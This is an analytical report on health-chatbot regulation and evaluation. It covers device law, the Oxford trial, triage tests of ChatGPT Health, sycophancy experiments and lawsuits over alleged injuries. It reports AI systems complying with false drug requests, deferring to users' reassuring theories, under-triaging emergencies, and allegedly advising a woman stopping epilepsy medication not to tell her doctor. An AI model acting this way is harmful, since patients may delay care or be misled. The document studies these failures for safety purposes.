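Neither regulator treats foreseeable public use as enough to create a medical purpose. The MHRA treats such use as a matter of safe design. In July 2026 it issued guidance on voice tools such as scribes, noting that many of them run on general-purpose language models. According to the law firm Bristows' analysis, *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, makers should anticipate misuse and design against it even if their product has no medical purpose. Under the Australian guidance, the deciding factor is whether the developer has become aware of the use. That condition is easy to meet for ChatGPT, so the same facts that leave it outside device law in Britain could bring it under device law in Australia.

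Neither regulator gives much weight to a disclaimer once a product has a medical function. Bristows reports that the MHRA regards "not for diagnosis" as a kind of safety warning, and an inadequate one. The TGA takes a similar view of apps that record a baby's movements during pregnancy. Developers may present them as diaries, but the TGA considers them devices because they are intended to prevent harm to the foetus. It worries that a mother who has logged some kicks will feel reassured and delay seeking help. An assistant that recommends an antacid for chest pain poses the same danger. The comparison with ChatGPT is limited, however, because a kick counter has one obvious use. For a product with thousands of uses, a disclaimer may still help to show that the maker claims no medical purpose. American lawyers dispute this point over ChatGPT Health.

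When one company builds on another's model, the TGA places responsibility on the company that gives the product its medical purpose. In its example, a developer buys a general language model and tailors it to warn hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The TGA says this developer is the manufacturer because it changed the model's intended purpose. British practice appears to be the same, since the maker of TORTUS, rather than the supplier of an underlying model, declared the product a device.

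This allocation makes sense because the supplier of a general model can't know every product that others will build with it. But the manufacturer has to prove the safety of a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect. The TGA's review found that some developers limit access to information about their training data and tests while expecting health care providers to check the outputs. OpenAI supplies both the model and the product in ChatGPT, so no other company would be the manufacturer.

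## A randomised trial of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

A regulator could test a health chatbot by giving it clear descriptions of patients, or by watching members of the public use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports both kinds of test on three language models, including a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The models almost always named a relevant condition when they received the full description of a patient. People who used the same models to assess the same patients named one about a third of the time at best.

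The participants faced the common decision of whether to seek care and how urgently. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots' triage advice, cites a KFF poll of Americans who get health information from AI. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The cases ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lungs and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario described the reader as the patient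 and included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

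Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the trial continued until every group had given 600 responses. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted the level of care as correct if it matched the doctors' choice, and the list of conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

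### The models alone and the people using them

The researchers also gave the scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models, 60 times per model for each scenario.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

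People with a chatbot were also worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, who didn't have one. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct level of care. About 43% of choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. All four groups tended to under-triage, choosing less urgent care than the patient needed.

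Bean and colleagues write on their project page that people are "better off using online searches" or their own judgment. That fits the result for identifying conditions but overstates the result for choosing a level of care. For the 58-year-old man with the tight chest, getting to hospital matters more than naming the cause, and the chatbots had no clear effect on that kind of decision. The trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction, because with 600 responses in each group, a difference of less than about six percentage points between one chatbot and the control group would not have been statistically significant.

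The gap between models and people is probably also smaller than the figures for conditions suggest. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so longer lists had a better chance. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for "all" relevant conditions will usually name several. The comparison on level of care is fairer because everyone had to give a single answer. Average accuracy there fell from 56.3% for the models alone to below 44.2% for people using them, and the drop for Llama 3 was not statistically significant. The models alone were also wrong almost half the time, so they would have been unreliable even with perfect communication.

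### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for how often the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The success rate therefore dropped twice, from about 95% to about 69% during the conversation, and then to below 34.5% when people wrote down their answers. The second drop was larger. In many cases the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition and the person didn't include it in their answer.

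The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, but gave people little help in choosing among them. Of the conditions that people then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

To understand the first drop, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, because patients often don't know which symptoms are important.

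Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail partly explains the difference, but GPT-4o could have asked about it, and a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention even if it didn't start suddenly.

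The models themselves made some of the mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused its reply on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One conversation included an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, both of little use in Britain.

Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Such questions invite a sycophantic answer, much as the man with the tight chest does when he says it's probably indigestion. One participant trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident". But users could also correct a model. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, and the user led it to the right conclusion.

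### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted this

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with benchmarks, often made up of licensing exam questions. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of this kind. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on these questions than its users scored on identifying conditions. In 26 of the 30, it also scored higher than users did on choosing the level of care. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Models' exam scores on a topic were also only weakly related to how well users did on it, although some topics had very few questions (tinnitus had six), which would make any relationship harder to detect.

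A more realistic alternative is to have a second language model play the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, and had it consult each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, considerably better than the real participants. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none.

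The simulations were only weakly related to the human results for level of care, and showed no relationship for conditions. The second finding is uncertain because each estimate rests on ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error. A better simulator might also more closely imitate people who forget things or type half a sentence. Still, the simulated patients made the chatbots look safer than they were with real people, and overestimating safety is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

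Developers still use simulated patients. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, for example, reports a validation of a tool that guides patients to the right level of care. Such a test can show whether the tool responds well to a competent description of symptoms, but not how many people will give one.

### Limits of the trial

None of the participants had the symptoms they were asking about. The scenarios gave them every relevant fact in clear sentences, which a frightened person with chest pain does not have. But a real patient can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, and has much more at stake than the £2.25 that participants received. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, which the control group may have found easier to look up with a search engine than a rare disease.

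The researchers registered in advance how they would compare the four groups, which makes it harder to pick favourable analyses afterwards. They added the tests of the models alone later, to make sense of the human results. They had to replace 98 participants because GPT-4o or Llama 3 had stopped responding. Another 101 people dropped out after being assigned to a group, at similar rates in all four.

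The trial's most obvious limit is that all three models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones. AI-written summaries were also still uncommon in search results when the trial ran, whereas a control group today would often be reading a language model's answer too.

### Newer models and newer trials

Current systems are far better at diagnosis when they have good information. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. However, the cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes.

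Greater diagnostic ability should help with some of the failures in the Oxford trial, such as the bad advice about the headache. It helps less when a person leaves out the important symptom, unless the model also asks about it. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would ask (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). They wrote four cases that open with a short, vague message and reveal the danger later. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

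One case began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". All three models gave home care advice and listed warning signs, but none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which together with vomiting can mean a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. In another case, a 60-year-old with pain in the upper abdomen planned to have a drink and go to sleep. Two of the three models began with self-care advice, and one of them suggested a heating pad and ginger tea, although upper abdominal pain can come from the heart.

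The models did much better when the opening message sounded alarming. All three answered "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions. Once the patient stated a dangerous plan, they also corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. The man with the tight chest might therefore get good advice from a current assistant if he mentions his chest, but worse advice if he only says he has indigestion.

A short instruction to ask questions first eliminated the premature advice in all 12 conversations. That is encouraging, because a company could quickly add such an instruction to its product. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the patient with diabetes about illness or medicines in its first reply. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model under each condition, with scripted or simulated patients. Their results therefore show that one cause of the gap persisted into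 2026, but they do not measure the gap.

A repeat of the Oxford trial with current assistants would measure it directly. The closest study in design is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a randomised trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology with 6,360 participants. According to Veeva's listing, it compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone and with doctors' decisions. The trial ended in July 2025, so it too predates the assistants people use now.

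Other researchers have tested systems made for medicine. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot designed with a local community, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a diagnostic system in a primary care clinic. A purpose-built system may interview patients more thoroughly than ChatGPT, so good results from one would not apply to ChatGPT. There is also little evidence about what people do after using a chatbot. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on symptom assessment relied largely on what people said they intended to do, rather than on whether they followed the advice or sought care.

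It is therefore unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Newer models probably lose less accuracy during the conversation, since they can infer more from an incomplete message. The larger loss in 2024 came afterwards, when people chose among the suggestions. A model could reduce that loss by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list, but this would also make wrong advice easier to follow.

### Human factors evidence

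Device regulators use the terms "usability" and "human factors" for evidence about whether the intended users can operate a product safely. The maker of an insulin pen, for instance, needs to know both that the pen delivers the dose accurately and that a patient with poor eyesight can set the right dose. For a health chatbot, the equivalent is evidence about whether an ordinary person who uses it makes the right decision. A test of the model alone can't show this, however many cases it includes, because it leaves out the person who decides what to type and what to believe.

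Bean and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators consider testing with human users before any deployment in health care. Cost should not be a major obstacle, since the 1,298 participants were recruited at £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Frequent updates are a bigger problem, but collecting the data took less than eight weeks, so a company could run a trial of this size before each major release. Academic publication is much slower. The Oxford results appeared about 16 months after the last participant finished.

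Trials with real users have another advantage for finding alignment failures, because people volunteer their own theories, such as that stress or indigestion is causing the symptoms. But 600 conversations per model are too few to catch rare dangerous answers, so large automated tests would still be needed.

A regulator would also have to decide what a chatbot's users should be compared with. OpenAI's argument about access concerns people who can't see a doctor in good time, and their realistic alternative is a search engine, as in the Oxford trial. Compared with search engines, the 2024 chatbots offered no measurable benefit in choosing care, which undercuts the argument. But they did no measurable harm to that decision either, and nobody regulates a search engine as a medical device. If the regulator instead required most users to choose the right level of care, both would have failed.

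## Tests of emergency advice and of agreement with false claims

The Oxford trial measured how well people and chatbots did together. Other researchers have tested the assistants alone, giving them clear, complete descriptions of patients to see whether they recommend the right level of care. A few of these tests also show whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or from a tendency to agree with the user.

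### The test of ChatGPT Health

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after OpenAI announced it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians independently chose the right level of care for each of the 60 resulting cases. They settled on a single level for half the cases and accepted two neighbouring levels for the rest, which were called "edge" cases.

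The researchers made 16 variants of every vignette. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a barrier such as poor insurance made care hard to get, and whether someone had offered an opinion on the symptoms, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". They sent each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation. The results below are for the cases with one right answer.

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct | Main error |
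|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | Over-triage, mostly to a scheduled appointment |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | Under-triage, always to 24–48 hours |

The last row made the news because ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. But that percentage comes from 64 responses about only two patients. One was a 36-year-old man with asthma who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in 28 of 32 responses. The other was a 23-year-old man with diabetic ketoacidosis, the build-up of acids in the blood that can follow missed insulin. It under-triaged him in 5 of 32 responses, all to the version of his case that included laboratory results.

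The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta) and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including these responses would have made the under-triage rate 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

The asthma answers are still worrying. In one, ChatGPT Health called the man's slightly high carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the assistant recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is likely to progress.

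ChatGPT Health over-triaged a man with an ordinary sore throat in 13 of 16 responses, telling him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It did so in none of 16 responses once he reported a negative strep test and a normal white cell count. Across all the clear cases, adding findings like these, which most people at home don't have, raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%.

### Friends' opinions and crisis messages

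In the edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the message included someone else's opinion and in 3.3% when it didn't. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Shifts toward less urgent care, which the paper's abstract emphasises, made up only 21 of the 40, and the opinions included false alarms as well as false reassurance. Nearly all the shifted recommendations were still acceptable to the physicians. In the clear cases, opinions had no significant effect.

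Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either, though the test was too small to rule out an important difference.

The most troubling result concerns the "Help is available" banner that ChatGPT can display, which links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes tested about suicidal thoughts. In one vignette, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when he added that his blood tests were normal. Blood tests don't show whether someone will take an overdose. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

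### How much depended on the answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, and that few people had access to it yet.

The complaint about method is partly justified. In every message, Ramaswamy and colleagues told the assistant to pick one of four letters, to rely only on the information given, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. They acknowledge that this format excludes the hedged advice an open conversation might produce. They also argue that real users would do worse because they describe their symptoms less completely, and the Oxford trial supports this argument.

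Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the complaint in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first used 17 scenarios they had written, and the results supported OpenAI's position. On an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. An early version of the paper concluded that the answer format, not the models' capability, caused the failures.

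Then they ran the original 60 vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and overall accuracy no longer improved with free answers. They dropped the general claim. For the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rates were:

| | Model gives a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

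The 16.7% rate can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, because the retest left out the variants with friends' opinions and obstacles to care. On the same four messages, ChatGPT Health had made one error, or 25%. There are too few cases to tell whether the six models are better. In a separate check that included those variants, GPT-5.2 advised the asthma and ketoacidosis patients to go to hospital every time, while Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 asthma messages and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis messages. Claude Opus's advice varied most when the message included someone's opinion.

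The free answers look less alarming than the 50% figure. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis patient who had no laboratory results told him to check his glucose and ketones now, to get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scale had no level for "today", so the two language models that scored the answers put this advice under 24 to 48 hours. A physician who audited a sample judged one such reply, and one to the asthma patient, appropriate and safe. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at all, so some of the original "errors" may be disagreements between doctors.

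Fraile Navarro and colleagues are probably right that a single rate from a single format means little, but their defence of the free answers is weaker. In 60% of those answers, the advice to escalate depended on something the patient still had to check or report. That works if the patient does so, but people in the Oxford trial often failed to use the chatbot's suggestions in their own decisions, and a patient with ketoacidosis may be too ill to follow a plan with three conditions.

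They want the next tests to let a model ask questions and receive scripted answers before anyone scores its advice. Hua and colleagues took a small step in that direction with their four cases, in which most first replies gave home-care advice too early.

### Tests on other conditions and newer models

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found the opposite bias in psychiatry. They gave 15 models 112 vignettes, with messages that contained every relevant fact and were typically over 500 words long. The models rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, though the margin of error runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. Of the 786 wrong answers, 97% were too urgent. For patients who needed an assessment within a week, the models chose the right level of urgency only about a fifth of the time.

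The 23 misses resembled the asthma case. The models often identified that the person was deteriorating badly but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 misses and in 96% of all answers, so a user can't rely on a model's stated confidence to spot a miss.

Newer models were not consistently safer in this test. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family, the newer model recognized emergencies better in two, equally well in one and slightly worse in one.

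Assistants still have difficulty with breathing problems, which accounted for most of the under-triaged emergencies in the Mount Sinai test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how three more recent assistants answered patients' respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates of 8% to 22% are well below the 51.6% in the Mount Sinai test, but the questions were different, so they don't show how much assistants have improved since January.

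### A request the models could recognise as false

An experiment in *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen et al., 2025, npj Digital Medicine) comes much closer to establishing why a model went wrong than these triage tests, none of which was designed to do that. It used drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Britain).

The researchers first asked five models to match brand names of drugs with their generic names, which the models could always do. They then made 50 requests that contradicted this knowledge. In one, the user said that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so anyone who followed the note would keep taking the drug they were trying to avoid.

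According to Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group where the researchers work, the three OpenAI models complied with every request. One of Meta's two Llama models complied much less often. The models had already passed the matching test, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the result.

The researchers then added to the prompt a statement that the models could refuse, or a reminder to recall the medical facts before answering. With both additions, OpenAI's models refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. The prompt did not include the fact that Tylenol is acetaminophen, so the models must already have had that information.

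Finally, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models, training them further on a small set of illogical requests paired with suitable refusals. The two models then refused 99% to 100% of such requests and did about as well as before on general and biomedical benchmarks.

Part of the failure may have another explanation. A model that answers correctly when asked whether Tylenol is acetaminophen may still not retrieve that fact while writing a note. The reminder to recall the facts would help with this problem, while permission to refuse would help with excessive compliance. Neither problem is a lack of knowledge, but only excessive compliance is clearly sycophancy. Writing a note on request also differs from advising someone about their own symptoms.

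The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are certainly out of date. Current models usually corrected a patient's dangerous plan in the test by Hua and colleagues, but Claude Opus's answers to the asthma and ketoacidosis messages suggest that a friend's reassurance could still sway a model released this year. The method is still useful. A tester could first ask the model whether an aching left arm can be a sign of a heart attack, then compare its answers to the man of 58 with and without his theory.

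### False details in hospital notes

Medical records contain mistakes, so people who connect theirs to an assistant add another source of error. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in The Lancet Digital Health (February 2026) that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The researchers placed false medical claims in realistic hospital notes and social media discussions, and checked whether the models repeated them. One discharge note included the false advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk.

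The models accepted false claims much more often from hospital notes than from social media. This is partly sensible, because a doctor's note deserves more trust than a stranger's post. But the false claims in the two settings were different, and those in the notes may have been harder to spot. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the researchers did not first confirm that each model had the information needed to reject the claims, so the study can't show whether a model accepted a claim because it lacked that information or because it deferred to the text.

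Models with extra medical training were not necessarily safer, according to heise online's *Medical False Statements*. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. A regulator who looked only at how often models accepted false claims would have ranked it first.

### How OpenAI scores health answers

Developers also run their own tests, and the best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model must answer. TechRound reports that 262 doctors helped write it and that it has 48,562 scoring criteria. An answer earns up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the answer meets. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-4.1's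 judgements agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

For the man with the tight chest, the criteria might award 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining that heartburn and heart attacks can feel alike, and 4 for clear language. An answer that clearly explains the similarity but suggests seeing a doctor tomorrow would earn 10 of the 20 points, or 50%, the same score as a harmless but incomplete answer about vitamins.

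Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, scored 32.0% on HealthBench, and OpenAI's later o3 scored 59.8%, according to a chart from OpenAI. The company now reports results mainly on HealthBench Professional, a harder benchmark of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. In April 2026 doctors' own answers scored 43.7% on it and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, as The Decoder reported. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave these figures:

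| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

These are launch figures, and OpenAI ran the Claude tests itself and used its GPT-5.4 to grade them, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one performs better.

In June OpenAI also described a comparison of its consumer model with doctors. Physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to theirs, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for needed context. This is good evidence that the model writes better single answers than most people could get from a doctor by message. It is weaker evidence about rare dangerous answers,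 since the physicians reviewed 3,500 responses in total, from doctors and several models.

National Law Review's *HealthBench* claims that the benchmark "establishes baselines for regulatory review and compliance". The benchmark would help a regulator detect some failures. Emergency referral and asking for context are two of its seven themes, so a model that regularly told heart attack patients to rest in bed would lose points.

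Rare dangerous advice would barely affect a model's HealthBench score. If a model gave dangerous advice in 50 of the 5,000 conversations and scored zero on each instead of full marks, its average would fall by only one percentage point. HealthBench also doesn't pair each conversation with a version that leaves out the user's own theory, so it can lower the score of an answer that wrongly agrees about indigestion without showing why the model agreed. The conversations are fixed up to the last message, so the test doesn't show how the model's own advice would have changed over the next 20 messages.

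OpenAI's evaluations would not cover the crisis banner, which is part of the ChatGPT product, because OpenAI runs them in a research setting or through its programming interface. It says that answers there may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. A regulator would have to test the product that people use, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

### Six kinds of failure

A single bad answer can belong in two rows of the table, because some rows describe what is wrong with the advice (under-triage and over-triage) and others describe how the model behaves (sycophancy, invented facts, false confidence and drift).

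| Failure | Example | Alignment failure or gap in knowledge? | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Telling a man having a heart attack to see a doctor tomorrow | Either | Emergencies with an agreed level of care |
| Over-triage | Sending someone with an ordinary sore throat to a doctor | Either | Mild cases in the same test |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing that it is indigestion because the user said so | Alignment failure | The same case with and without the user's theory |
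| Invented facts | Giving a safe dose that no source supports | Usually a gap in knowledge | Checking each claim against reliable sources |
| False confidence | Sounding equally sure of right and wrong answers | Either | Comparing stated confidence with accuracy |
| Drift over a long conversation | Urging a hospital visit at first, then dropping the subject | Usually an alignment failure, since the earlier advice shows the knowledge | Long conversations scored at every turn |

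This section has the least evidence on drift over long conversations, because the triage tests and the drug experiment all used single messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

The asthma answers show how hard it can be to fill in the third column. ChatGPT Health identified the rising carbon dioxide and interpreted it correctly, which might suggest an alignment failure. But it usually gave the same advice whether or not a friend had played down the symptoms, so there is little sign of sycophancy. More likely, it had a poor grasp of how quickly an asthma attack can get worse. Training against sycophancy would not help that patient, just as more medical knowledge might do little for the man who has already decided that he has indigestion.

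## Reported injuries and who must report them

The triage tests used invented patients, so wrong answers hurt nobody. Other reports describe real people who were harmed after taking ChatGPT's advice. These reports are harder to interpret than the tests because each leaves some link between the advice and the injury unproven.

### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes the best-documented injury. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. Too much bromide can cause psychosis. He recovered during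 a three-week stay.

Once he was better, he told his doctors how it had happened. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the advice was always to cut down on sodium. As an experiment, he decided to cut out chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, where he read that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months.

His doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they thought the answer he read was probably about some other use, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may have recommended bromide as a seasoning, or it may have correctly answered a chemistry question and he then applied the answer to his diet. When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning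 or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what answer he received.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms. These include its usual disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, which fits poorly because the man had no diagnosis and was trying to eat better. The terms also tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a sole source, which is more relevant here.

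### Two deaths in court

Sam Nelson, a college student, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, on the day he died. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers, adds that ChatGPT failed to recognise signs that he was dying and did not tell him to get medical help. It also states that the fatal combination included alcohol, but does not attribute the drinking to ChatGPT's advice.

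OpenAI replied that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. The lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, a notoriously sycophantic model that OpenAI retired in February 2026. The reply is relevant to whether current users are in danger, but not to whether the company is liable for Nelson's death.

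Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026. She had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. She was about to lose her job and feared that trouble with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another, so she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that she went from 400 mg a day to nothing. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule of about 25 days and later sped it up. They say it described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery and once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026).

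Some of this account doesn't depend on the complaint. WPXI reports that The New York Times examined logs in which Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT mostly did not tell her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but it occasionally did, and a tester who happened to sample one of those replies would have passed it.

The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills people who take their medication. Stopping an anti-seizure drug makes seizures more likely, and frequent seizures raise the risk of this kind of death, so the family's claim is medically plausible. The length of the schedule proves little, because the drug's American label recommends a taper of at least two weeks once a prescriber has decided to stop it. The allegations about what ChatGPT said after the seizures began are more serious. Much of the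 advice Wan received is on record, but its role in her death is disputed. The advice given to the man with bromide poisoning is lost, although the cause of his illness is certain.

Survivors have also sued. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. According to the allegations described in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, ChatGPT told him to see a physician at first but stopped doing so in later conversations, which would be an example of drift.

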